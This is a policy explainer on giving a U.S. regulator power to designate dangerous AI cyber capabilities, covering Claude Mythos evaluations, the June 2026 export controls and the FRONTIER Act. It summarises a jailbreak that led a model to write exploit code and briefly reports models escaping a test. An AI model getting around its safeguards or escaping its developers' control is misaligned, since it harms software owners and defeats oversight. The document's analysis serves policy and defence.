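# Giving a U.S. regulator power to designate dangerous AI capabilities: disclosure, pre-release review and sector cyber defence

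## What it means to designate an AI capability, and why the question arose

A capability-designation mandate is a proposed kind of U.S. law under which a public authority would place certain abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) systems in a legal category. This designation would require developers, agencies and infrastructure companies to take precautions. The debate is mostly about the ability to find flaws in software and turn them into working attacks. As of early December 2026, the United States has no such federal law. It has an executive order and an accord with six companies, both voluntary. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would make some of the duties binding.

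Under the mandate, somebody measures what an AI model can do, and an authority compares the result with a threshold and decides whether to designate the capability. Designation brings three duties into force. The first is coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can fix or defend against a danger before telling the public, on an agreed timetable. The second is pre-release review, in which government or a licensed outside body examines a model before its wider release. The third is preparation in exposed sectors such as banking and energy, where companies and their supervisors get ready for attacks that the capability makes easier to carry out. A bad measurement undermines every later step, and designation has no practical effect unless it triggers duties.

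### Capability, model, developer or use

A government can aim its rules at several things, and its choice determines who must comply. A rule that designates a capability might name the ability to write working attacks on up-to-date software without human help. The rule would then apply to any model with that ability, regardless of the developer's size.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, designates individual models based on their cyber capabilities. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a secret process for benchmarking those capabilities and leaves it to the director of the National Security Agency to determine which models count as "covered frontier models".

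A government can designate an AI developer for reasons unrelated to what its models can do. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a supply-chain risk to national security. The dispute was over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Claude for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn't Ready* (Bailey, 2026).

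Colorado's AI Act regulates particular uses of AI. White, in *New AI model sparks alarm as governments brace for AI-driven cyberattacks*, describes its target as discrimination by AI tools in sensitive matters such as employment, housing and education. Use rules suit that kind of harm, but they add little against hacking, which is already a crime, because hackers will not comply with requirements such as filing impact assessments. Rules for developers above a certain size are easy to administer, but they miss small firms with dangerous models. A capability rule fits the danger most closely, but it requires the most difficult measurements.

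### Terms and bodies

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. The legal definition varies. The FRONTIER Act, according to PolicyRisk's summary, would include models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, while the executive order uses its secret cyber threshold.

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make it do something its makers never intended. An exploit is the input or code that takes advantage of the mistake, for instance to crash the program or run the attacker's commands. An attack needs both, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) warns against treating finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits as the same skill. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers do not yet know about. Once they know, they can write a patch, a corrected piece of code, but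 the danger lasts until the owners of the affected machines install it. Critical infrastructure means the systems, such as power, water, banking, communications and hospitals, whose failure would endanger a country's security, economy or public health.

A handful of federal bodies recur throughout the debate:

- The Department of Commerce houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models by agreement with their developers.
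- The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models are covered frontier models.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, directs the defence of civilian federal networks and helps infrastructure operators with theirs.
- The Treasury is responsible for the security of the financial sector and leads the clearinghouse that the executive order created to coordinate the finding and patching of flaws.
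- The Federal Reserve is the central bank and supervises many of the largest banking groups.
- Sector risk management agencies are the federal departments that each look after the security of one infrastructure sector, as the Treasury does for finance.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a new general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would not make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the reason was that AI models could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and such abilities would soon spread to developers less careful about them. To give defenders a head start, the company shared the model with eleven launch partners: the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon's cloud arm; the chip and network equipment makers Nvidia, Broadcom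 and Cisco; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

Project Glasswing's initial named partners included one bank and no utility or hospital. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries on June 2, with power, water and healthcare among the new sectors. By then, the first partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws.

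In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe the company's own tests. They put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection, gave the model a one-paragraph prompt to find a security vulnerability, and let it work without intervening. The model read the code, identified possible flaws, ran the program to check them, and wrote a bug report if it found one. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, and a final copy screened out trivial reports.

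In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the model found a 27-year-old flaw in the code that handles network acknowledgements. The code never checked where an acknowledged range of data began. Anyone able to connect to the machine could crash it by sending a starting number so far from the expected one that the arithmetic overflowed and triggered a condition that should have been impossible. The thousand runs that produced this and several dozen other findings cost less than $20,000.

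Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, turned known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. In a separate test across roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source projects, Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully patched targets, which Opus 4.6 never did. Anthropic engineers without security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. Carlini and colleagues add that nobody had trained the model specifically for any of this. The skill came with general gains in coding and reasoning, so developers may not know a model has it until they test for it.

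Anthropic was reporting results on its own product, and outsiders could check few of them in April. More than 99% of the flaws still had no patch, so the company withheld the details and published cryptographic fingerprints that would let others confirm later what it had held. Outside reviewers hired by Anthropic gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports. The model did not always succeed. It found a flaw in software that isolates cloud customers from one another but could not build a working exploit for it.

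The AI Security Institute, a British government body, published independent measurements in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. On expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. The institute also simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulation had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

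A month later the institute reported that a newer version had finished the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts. It also finished an industrial-control simulation, which no earlier model had completed, in three of ten. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, took this as a sign of new capabilities. Epoch AI instead attributes the industrial-control result to the version that Glasswing partners had been using since April 7, and says that some early evaluations had used a weaker internal version. A regulator who set a threshold from the first published scores would therefore have underestimated the model already in use.

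Epoch AI's review, published on June 11, pooled about fifteen benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in developing exploits, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, but Glasswing had also greatly increased funding for searches, and earlier models might have found many of the same bugs. For the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview produced one minor flaw and four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that exploitation had clearly improved but that the practical gain in discovery was uncertain, with fewer false positives and better ranking of severity the likelier improvements there. A legal category defined only as "finding and exploiting flaws"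 would therefore combine a skill that has good current tests with one that, in June, had almost none.

Some security practitioners still thought the alarm was excessive. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reports that Isaac Evans, who runs the software security firm Semgrep, accepted that the model was a real technical advance but said the policy response went beyond what anyone knew about the model's effect in the field.

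### The gap, and the case for leaving it to coordination

Anthropic chose to hold the model back, but no federal body had an established procedure for requiring it to. None could require a company to disclose that it had such a model, submit it for testing, or warn the banks and utilities whose software it could break. Rosen and Covino point out in *After Mythos* that CAISI has no statutory authority, and that its testing agreements appear to cover only models that companies intend to release to the public.

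Anthropic says it talked to U.S. officials, but it decided who got access and set its own timetable for publishing flaws, at most 135 days after reporting them to the software's maintainers. Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis described the company as "behaving like a regulator". American Action Forum's *The Mythos Breakthrough* relays the complaint that a few U.S. firms gained protection while everyone else stayed exposed. Even if Anthropic judged well in April, no other developer had to follow its example. The company expected many rivals to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, with no assurance that they would release them with safeguards.

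The U.S. government soon acted without a procedure. On June 12 it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to switch both off for every customer to comply. The government's letter gave no specifics of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic objected to the order but said that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute.

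Bailey, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, draws a different lesson from Mythos. He argues that drug-style approval suits stable, well-understood products, whereas frontier AI's risks are hard to measure and its behaviour shifts between testing and deployment. He thinks the government's problem in the spring was a lack of information, and he proposes a "light-touch coordination framework" to address it. Developers would brief the government early, and in secret where necessary. CISA, the NSA and infrastructure operators would get faster access to the strongest models, and CAISI would be better staffed.

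Much of this argument is persuasive, and the June order largely follows it. The argument's weakness is that coordination requires both sides to be willing. Bailey himself blames part of Washington's surprise on the supply-chain designation, which had damaged relations with the company that had something to report. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the voluntary order could leave gaps if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the danger. The report leaves Congress to choose between continued voluntary engagement and required testing.

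### Chronology, April to December 2026

- April 7: Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview and launched Project Glasswing. OpenAI was preparing a similarly limited release, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).
- The same week: Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chairman Jerome Powell met large banks about the model, as White notes.
- May 5: CAISI announced testing agreements with three more developers, the subject of Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*.
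- May 6: A White House adviser floated drug-style approval of AI models, and the chief of staff backed away from it by evening, in Bailey's account.
- May 21: The White House called off the signing of a draft order that allowed 90 days of government access before release to other partners; the final text, as BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) explains, allows 30.
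- June 2: Trump signed Executive Order 14409.
- Early June: House members of both parties put out a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Cybersecurity Dive summarised.
- June 12: The government suspended foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- June 30: It lifted the controls, 18 days after Fable 5 went offline, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).
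- July 1: Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported a request to OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.
- July 23: Six House members introduced the FRONTIER Act. In September LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed it as pending in committee.
- July 23: Two House members introduced a bill for emergency shutdown orders, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test, an episode covered in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).
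- August 4: The White House reviewed its voluntary testing framework with developers and declined to publish it, as Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported.
- September 29: Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary.
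- October 6: Anthropic opened a three-tier access programme for security professionals and began moving Glasswing members into it.
- October 15: The White House AI task force had formally adopted its charter, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.
- December 3: The task force and the companies agreed to a December 31 deadline for hiring outside auditors. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds January dates for control standards and board reviews.

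## The legal power a regulator would need

If the companies that agreed on December 3 to hire outside auditors backed out, no AI statute would penalise them. A regulator needs legal authority to compel disclosure, testing or a delay in release. Several sources of that authority already exist, and the strongest was first used against an AI model in June.

### From agreements to export controls

Agreements with developers, such as CAISI's, are the weakest source of power because a developer that dislikes the terms can decline to sign. The Congressional Research Service notes that, in earlier agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI promised CAISI's parent agency access to major new models before and after release. Those agreements did not cover other frontier companies or provide for telling the public about the tests.

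An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can bind private companies only where the Constitution or a statute already gives the president power over them. The Supreme Court applied this limit in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), when it stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Executive Order 14409 names no statute that gives the president power over AI developers. In the Federal Register text, agencies "shall" design a framework through which developers "would be able to" offer their models for review. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

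Section 3(c) restricts only what agencies can read into section 3 of the order. It doesn't affect any power they hold under other laws, and Commerce used one of those powers ten days later. The next president can also easily revoke an executive order. Trump revoked President Biden's main AI order, signed in October 2023, on his first day back in office.

Procurement conditions have more force because the government is a large customer. An agency can refuse to buy a model unless the developer submits to testing, reports incidents or gives early access, and a contractor that breaks the terms can lose the contract. A company that does not need federal business can ignore these conditions. Presidents also cannot use purchasing for any purpose they like. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Atlanta held that the procurement statute probably did not authorise a vaccination requirement for contractors'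 staff. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the supply-chain designation of Anthropic, another use of purchasing power, "legally dubious".

The Defense Production Act of 1950 can bind companies even if they sell nothing to the government. It lets the president put defence orders ahead of a firm's other customers, allocate scarce materials, and demand information about the industrial base. Biden's order used the information power to make developers report on the training and safety testing of models above 10^26 computing operations, but that duty ended with the order. Much of the act also expires unless Congress renews it. A regulator could plausibly use the act to get test results or to give the NSA priority access to a model. Because the act deals with production, the regulator would struggle to find any power in it to stop a release.

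Export-control law can at least partly block the release of an AI model. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends controlled technology abroad. Releasing that technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). Commerce can impose the licence requirement on a single company through a private "is informed" letter that takes effect at once. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

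The 2018 act exempts these functions from the ordinary rules on public comment and court review of agency action. Violations carry civil and criminal penalties, and a control can last until Commerce withdraws it. The main gap is that the law covers exports, so it gives Commerce no obvious power over an American company serving American customers.

### The June 2026 export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a few Glasswing partners for defensive work. The government then learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the technique led Fable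 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

The severity of the jailbreak is still disputed. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and that the company refused. In Rozenshtein's account, Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the stronger model's full cyber abilities.

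Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a codebase and fix any flaws. It later reported that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the claim is specific, and if it is right, the report did not show any capability unique to Fable 5.

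Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, required the company to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person, anywhere. Gizmodo reports that Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) identifies two legal provisions in the letter. One, in the 2018 act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the export regulations, allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk of "military-intelligence" use.

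The second provision fits badly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that it concerns a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, whereas the letter covered all foreign nationals. The letter did not explain what military-intelligence use the models made possible. According to Gizmodo, it also did not mention cybersecurity, the reason officials gave in public.

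A larger difficulty is that using a model over the internet may not be an export. A customer who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer but not the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and said in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it.

Commerce could reply that access lets a rival copy the model by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this is unconvincing because the rules already exclude compiled software from deemed exports, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein is a little more sympathetic to the government, calling the legal framework "facially plausible". He thinks weights are the clearest case for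 control, and that some dangerous outputs might count as controlled technology. He also notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought existing law did not cover it.

Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking Lutnick to reverse the decision. On June 18 two Republicans and two Democrats in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, reproduced in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act sets out for emerging technologies, whether it had tested every model against the same standard, and what would have to happen for the restriction to end. On June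 23 the company Legion Legaltech sued in federal court in Washington.

On June 26, a second letter granted Anthropic a partial reprieve, letting it provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 U.S. institutions on an attached list, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. The government did not publish the list. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the letter did not mention Fable 5, and that officials also worried that some earlier recipients of Mythos were too closely linked to China.

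On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. According to Sobhan, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the option of reimposing the controls. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless coding requests.

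### Acting without a designation procedure

Export controls let Commerce take a model with millions of users offline within hours, which no public comment process could do. That speed would have mattered a great deal if the jailbreak had been as dangerous as Sacks said and the company had refused to act. Commerce's spokesman also made the fair point that the department had worked through its concerns in about two weeks.

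But the choice of law distorted the response. The order addressed a worry about hacking by restricting access according to nationality. It did not apply to American criminals, while foreign researchers at Anthropic lost access to the models they might have needed to fix the problem. Vetted defenders also lost access to Mythos 5, even though the jailbreak concerned Fable 5's safeguards.

Developers could not tell from the letter what would bring the same treatment. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin on vulnerability disclosure, noted that there was no published technical threshold and no visible way to appeal. The government's request to limit GPT-5.6 carried more weight because it had just shut down a competitor's product. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process behind the request was not quite "optimal".

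The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints to monitor. The June case does not support this for models that run on their developer's own servers, since one letter was enough. The argument is stronger for models whose weights anyone can download. Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator, makes a related point in CyberScoop's *Where's the Trump administration line on AI regulation?* (2026). Open and foreign models trail the U.S. frontier by an estimated four to seven months, so a restriction gains little time and may hurt law-abiding defenders more than it hurts attackers. Jordan Rae Kelly, who worked on cyber policy in Trump's first White House, sees merit in the administration's newer position but does not think it has been clear.

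In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, added "intrusion software" to its control list. The U.S. Commerce Department proposed rules in 2015 that would have covered ordinary security testing, and companies including Google and Facebook objected. According to *Policy Pulse*, Commerce did not adopt the proposal as written, and negotiators later added exemptions for vulnerability disclosure and incident response. Public comment exposed the mistake before the rules took effect, whereas a private letter would have put them into force the same evening.

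### What an authorising statute must contain

A new statute is the strongest source of power. It can bind any developer within U.S. jurisdiction, cover domestic use, and last until it expires, Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down. Two signers of the June letter, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, put forward the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) five weeks later. The text as introduced has most of the parts that were missing in June.

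| Element | What it is for | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Defined trigger | Developers know in advance when duties apply | Computing power and company size for most duties; "imminent catastrophic risk" for emergency orders |
| Findings | Officials must commit to facts and reasons | Written findings before a final emergency order |
| Notice and comment | Outsiders can correct a rule before it takes effect | Required for every regulation |
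| Record | A court has evidence to review | Developer sees the information behind an emergency order at a hearing |
| Deadlines | Neither side can stall | 180 days for the main regulations; emergency orders lapse unless renewed |
| Judicial review | Someone outside the agency can overturn a mistake | Federal district court in Washington reviews final emergency orders |
| Penalties | Compliance costs less than defiance | Up to $1 million a day for most breaches, $10 million a day for defying an emergency order |
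| Sunset | Congress has to look again | None for the act as a whole |

The bill's main omission is a power to designate capabilities. Large developers would have to publish the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but they would choose those thresholds themselves, subject to minimum requirements from Commerce. To create that power, Congress would have to add a public test and an official to apply it.

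A final emergency order may also lack a technical assessment. Commerce must attach one only if it has already published methods bearing on the question, and the emergency provisions do not require it to publish any. A secretary could therefore avoid the assessment by never issuing methods. There is also no sunset clause. A threshold based on 2026 models may be useless by 2029, and a fixed expiry date would make Congress revisit it, but a divided Congress could then let a useful law lapse.

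One clause of the bill responds directly to the events of June. It would make the bill's emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any attempt to do so by other means. But the clause covers only restrictions imposed on that stated ground. Lutnick's letter cited military-intelligence use, and a future secretary could do the same and argue that the clause did not apply.

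### How such a law would fare in court

The nondelegation doctrine holds that Congress cannot give away its power to make law, but in practice Congress needs only to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for lacking one in only one year, 1935. It applied the same test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), when it upheld a telephone subsidy scheme by six votes to three. The FRONTIER Act would probably pass this test. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. It also lets officials raise its computing and revenue thresholds but not lower them, which limits their discretion but would stop them from extending the law to smaller models that turn out to be dangerous.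 A bill that only told an agency to designate "dangerous capabilities" would be easier to challenge.

The major questions doctrine would be a greater obstacle to a regulator relying on old statutes than to one with a new statute. Under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency that claims power over a matter of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. Congress did not have chatbots in mind when it wrote the Defense Production Act, and few members can have been thinking of them in 2018. The government would argue that courts defer more on national security. That argument has been weaker since February 2026, when the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that a statute on international economic emergencies did not authorise tariffs, although the justices disagreed over whether the major questions doctrine applied. An express power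 to designate AI capabilities would remove most of this problem.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, but they still respect discretion that Congress has expressly given an agency. The FRONTIER Act directs Commerce to define by regulation what counts as a substantial modification of a model. It contains no similar instruction for "foreseeable and material risk", so the courts would decide what that phrase means. Several provisions also refer to lettered subsections of a definitions section that uses numbers. The drafters need to correct these references, because a company facing a fine of $1 million a day would have good reason to litigate over them.

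The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions, requires public comment on most binding rules and lets courts set aside arbitrary ones. Secret benchmarks are hard to reconcile with these requirements. If everything stayed secret, developers would have nothing to comment on and a judge would have little to review. A regulator could keep the test questions secret but publish the kind of ability it is testing for, the level that triggers designation and its reasons.

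Due process does not always require a hearing before the government acts. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court allowed inspectors to halt dangerous mining first and hold the hearing afterwards. But in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a case about a Chinese-owned company's wind farms, the federal appeals court in Washington held that an owner has the right to see and answer the unclassified evidence even when the order concerns national security. The June letter would have had trouble meeting that standard. The FRONTIER Act does better, but no court could review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional claims. Because a provisional order can last 45 days, an 18-day shutdown like June's could begin and end without an ordinary appeal to a judge.

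First Amendment claims are the hardest to predict. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that requiring export licences for encryption source code unconstitutionally restrained speech, but the court later withdrew the opinion. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit accepted that source code is protected expression. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit gave the government more room to regulate what code does than what it expresses.

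A designation based on a model's ability to break into computers would be easier to defend against a free-speech challenge because it concerns function. Model weights are also further from speech than source code is, because nobody reads them. Whether a model's answers count as speech is a harder question. Legion Legaltech argued in its complaint that Fable 5 and its outputs were "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from some sanctions.

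Reporting duties raise their own free-speech issue because they compel companies to speak. The Ninth Circuit held in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define categories such as hate speech. The results of a hacking test are more factual and less political, so a duty to report them should be easier to defend.

### State laws and the preemption bargain

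Some states have regulated frontier AI developers without waiting for Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report an incident, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

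Preemption is the power of Congress to override state law. The FRONTIER Act would preempt state rules on what developers disclose, who audits them and what incidents they report, but only where those rules concern catastrophic risk or serious safety incidents. Those are the central duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws. States could still enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers, regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect children, and set terms for their own purchases. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive, since they fall outside the three preempted areas.

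In return, the federal duties would be at least as strict in several respects. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, as in New York, and large ones would need an annual compliance audit. The very largest would also need a licensed private assessor, called an independent verification organization (IVO), to review their risk controls at least every six months. State attorneys general could request the reports and could sue for the federal penalties.

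The bill's sponsors say that a single national standard would avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A national standard makes practical sense because a frontier model is the same product in New York and California, and three audit regimes would compete for the few qualified auditors. States also lack the intelligence and secret test results needed to designate a cyber capability.

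Opponents fear that Congress will replace rules that work with weaker ones. The FRONTIER Act is a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). That earlier draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours and that labour unions and consumer advocates also criticised it. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower but has no end date.

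The timing is a problem even for someone who accepts the bargain. As introduced, the bill would give large developers at least a year to publish their federal frameworks and commission their first audits, but it would not delay preemption. California might therefore lose the power to enforce its framework rules well before federal ones replaced them. This is uncertain because the bill bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new" obligations, and a court could read that as excluding duties already in force. Congress could resolve the problem by letting each state duty continue until its federal equivalent begins.

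Congress has had little chance to grant a regulator this power. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September.

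## How a capability is tested and designated

Congress could base designation on the computing power used to train a model, the size of the company that built it, the model's performance in tests, or the harm it might cause. The FRONTIER Act uses all four, but it applies a computing-power threshold first. A model below that threshold is exempt from the bill's duties, however capable it is.

### Four possible triggers

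| Trigger | What the authority examines | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations performed in training | Developers know the figure in advance | Better training methods make it a poor guide to skill |
| Revenue and spending | Company accounts | Spares small firms | Misses small firms with dangerous models |
| Measured capability | Test results | Closest to the danger | Tests make errors and go out of date |
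| Expected harm | Likelihood and size of damage | Can cover dangers that have no test yet | Nobody can estimate the likelihood well |

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The FRONTIER Act sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning (extra training on narrower material) and reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers). Biden's order used the same figure, as did the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* and a testing bill covered in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal essay, argues that lawmakers should choose the metric carefully even if a law needs a clear cutoff.

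The 2024 bill covered large models designed for biology, chemistry, nuclear or cyber work. The FRONTIER Act covers only models "designed for generality of output", so it probably would not apply to a specialist hacking model, however large.

The bill places more duties on larger companies. Any company that has trained, or started to train, a model above the line is a frontier developer. It must publish a report with each new frontier model and report serious incidents. If the company and its affiliates took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months, it is a large frontier developer and must also publish a safety framework and commission an annual audit. For a very large frontier developer, which must also hire an IVO, the thresholds are more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending.

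Size tests spare start-ups, which Anthropic gave as a reason for supporting California's SB 53. California legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. But size is a good guide to danger only while dangerous models are expensive. Carnegie Endowment (2025) put the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. According to a note published by Willison (2025), Anthropic put the cost of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released early that year, at a few tens of millions. The bill's large tier also requires both revenue and spending, so it would exclude a laboratory that spent $3 billion but had no revenue.

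Capability tests try to measure the danger directly. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes simulations of large parts of an attack. For a biological weapon, testers might ask novices to simulate the main steps, some with the model and some without, and measure how much the model raises their success rate. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, warned that such evaluations were "not on track" for the role policymakers expect them to play.

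Expected harm appears in the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, with its line of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. (The sponsors' summary, Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary*, says "50+".) The incident must also be one of these kinds:

- The model gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
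- It carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

These thresholds suit biological weapons better than hacking. A thousand ransomware attacks on clinics, at $5 million each, would cost $5 billion, but no single attack would come near the threshold, so the campaign could meet it only if a court treated the attacks as one incident. The bill also does not define how likely the harm must be, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $2 billion loss might meet the definition even though a certain loss of $900 million would not.

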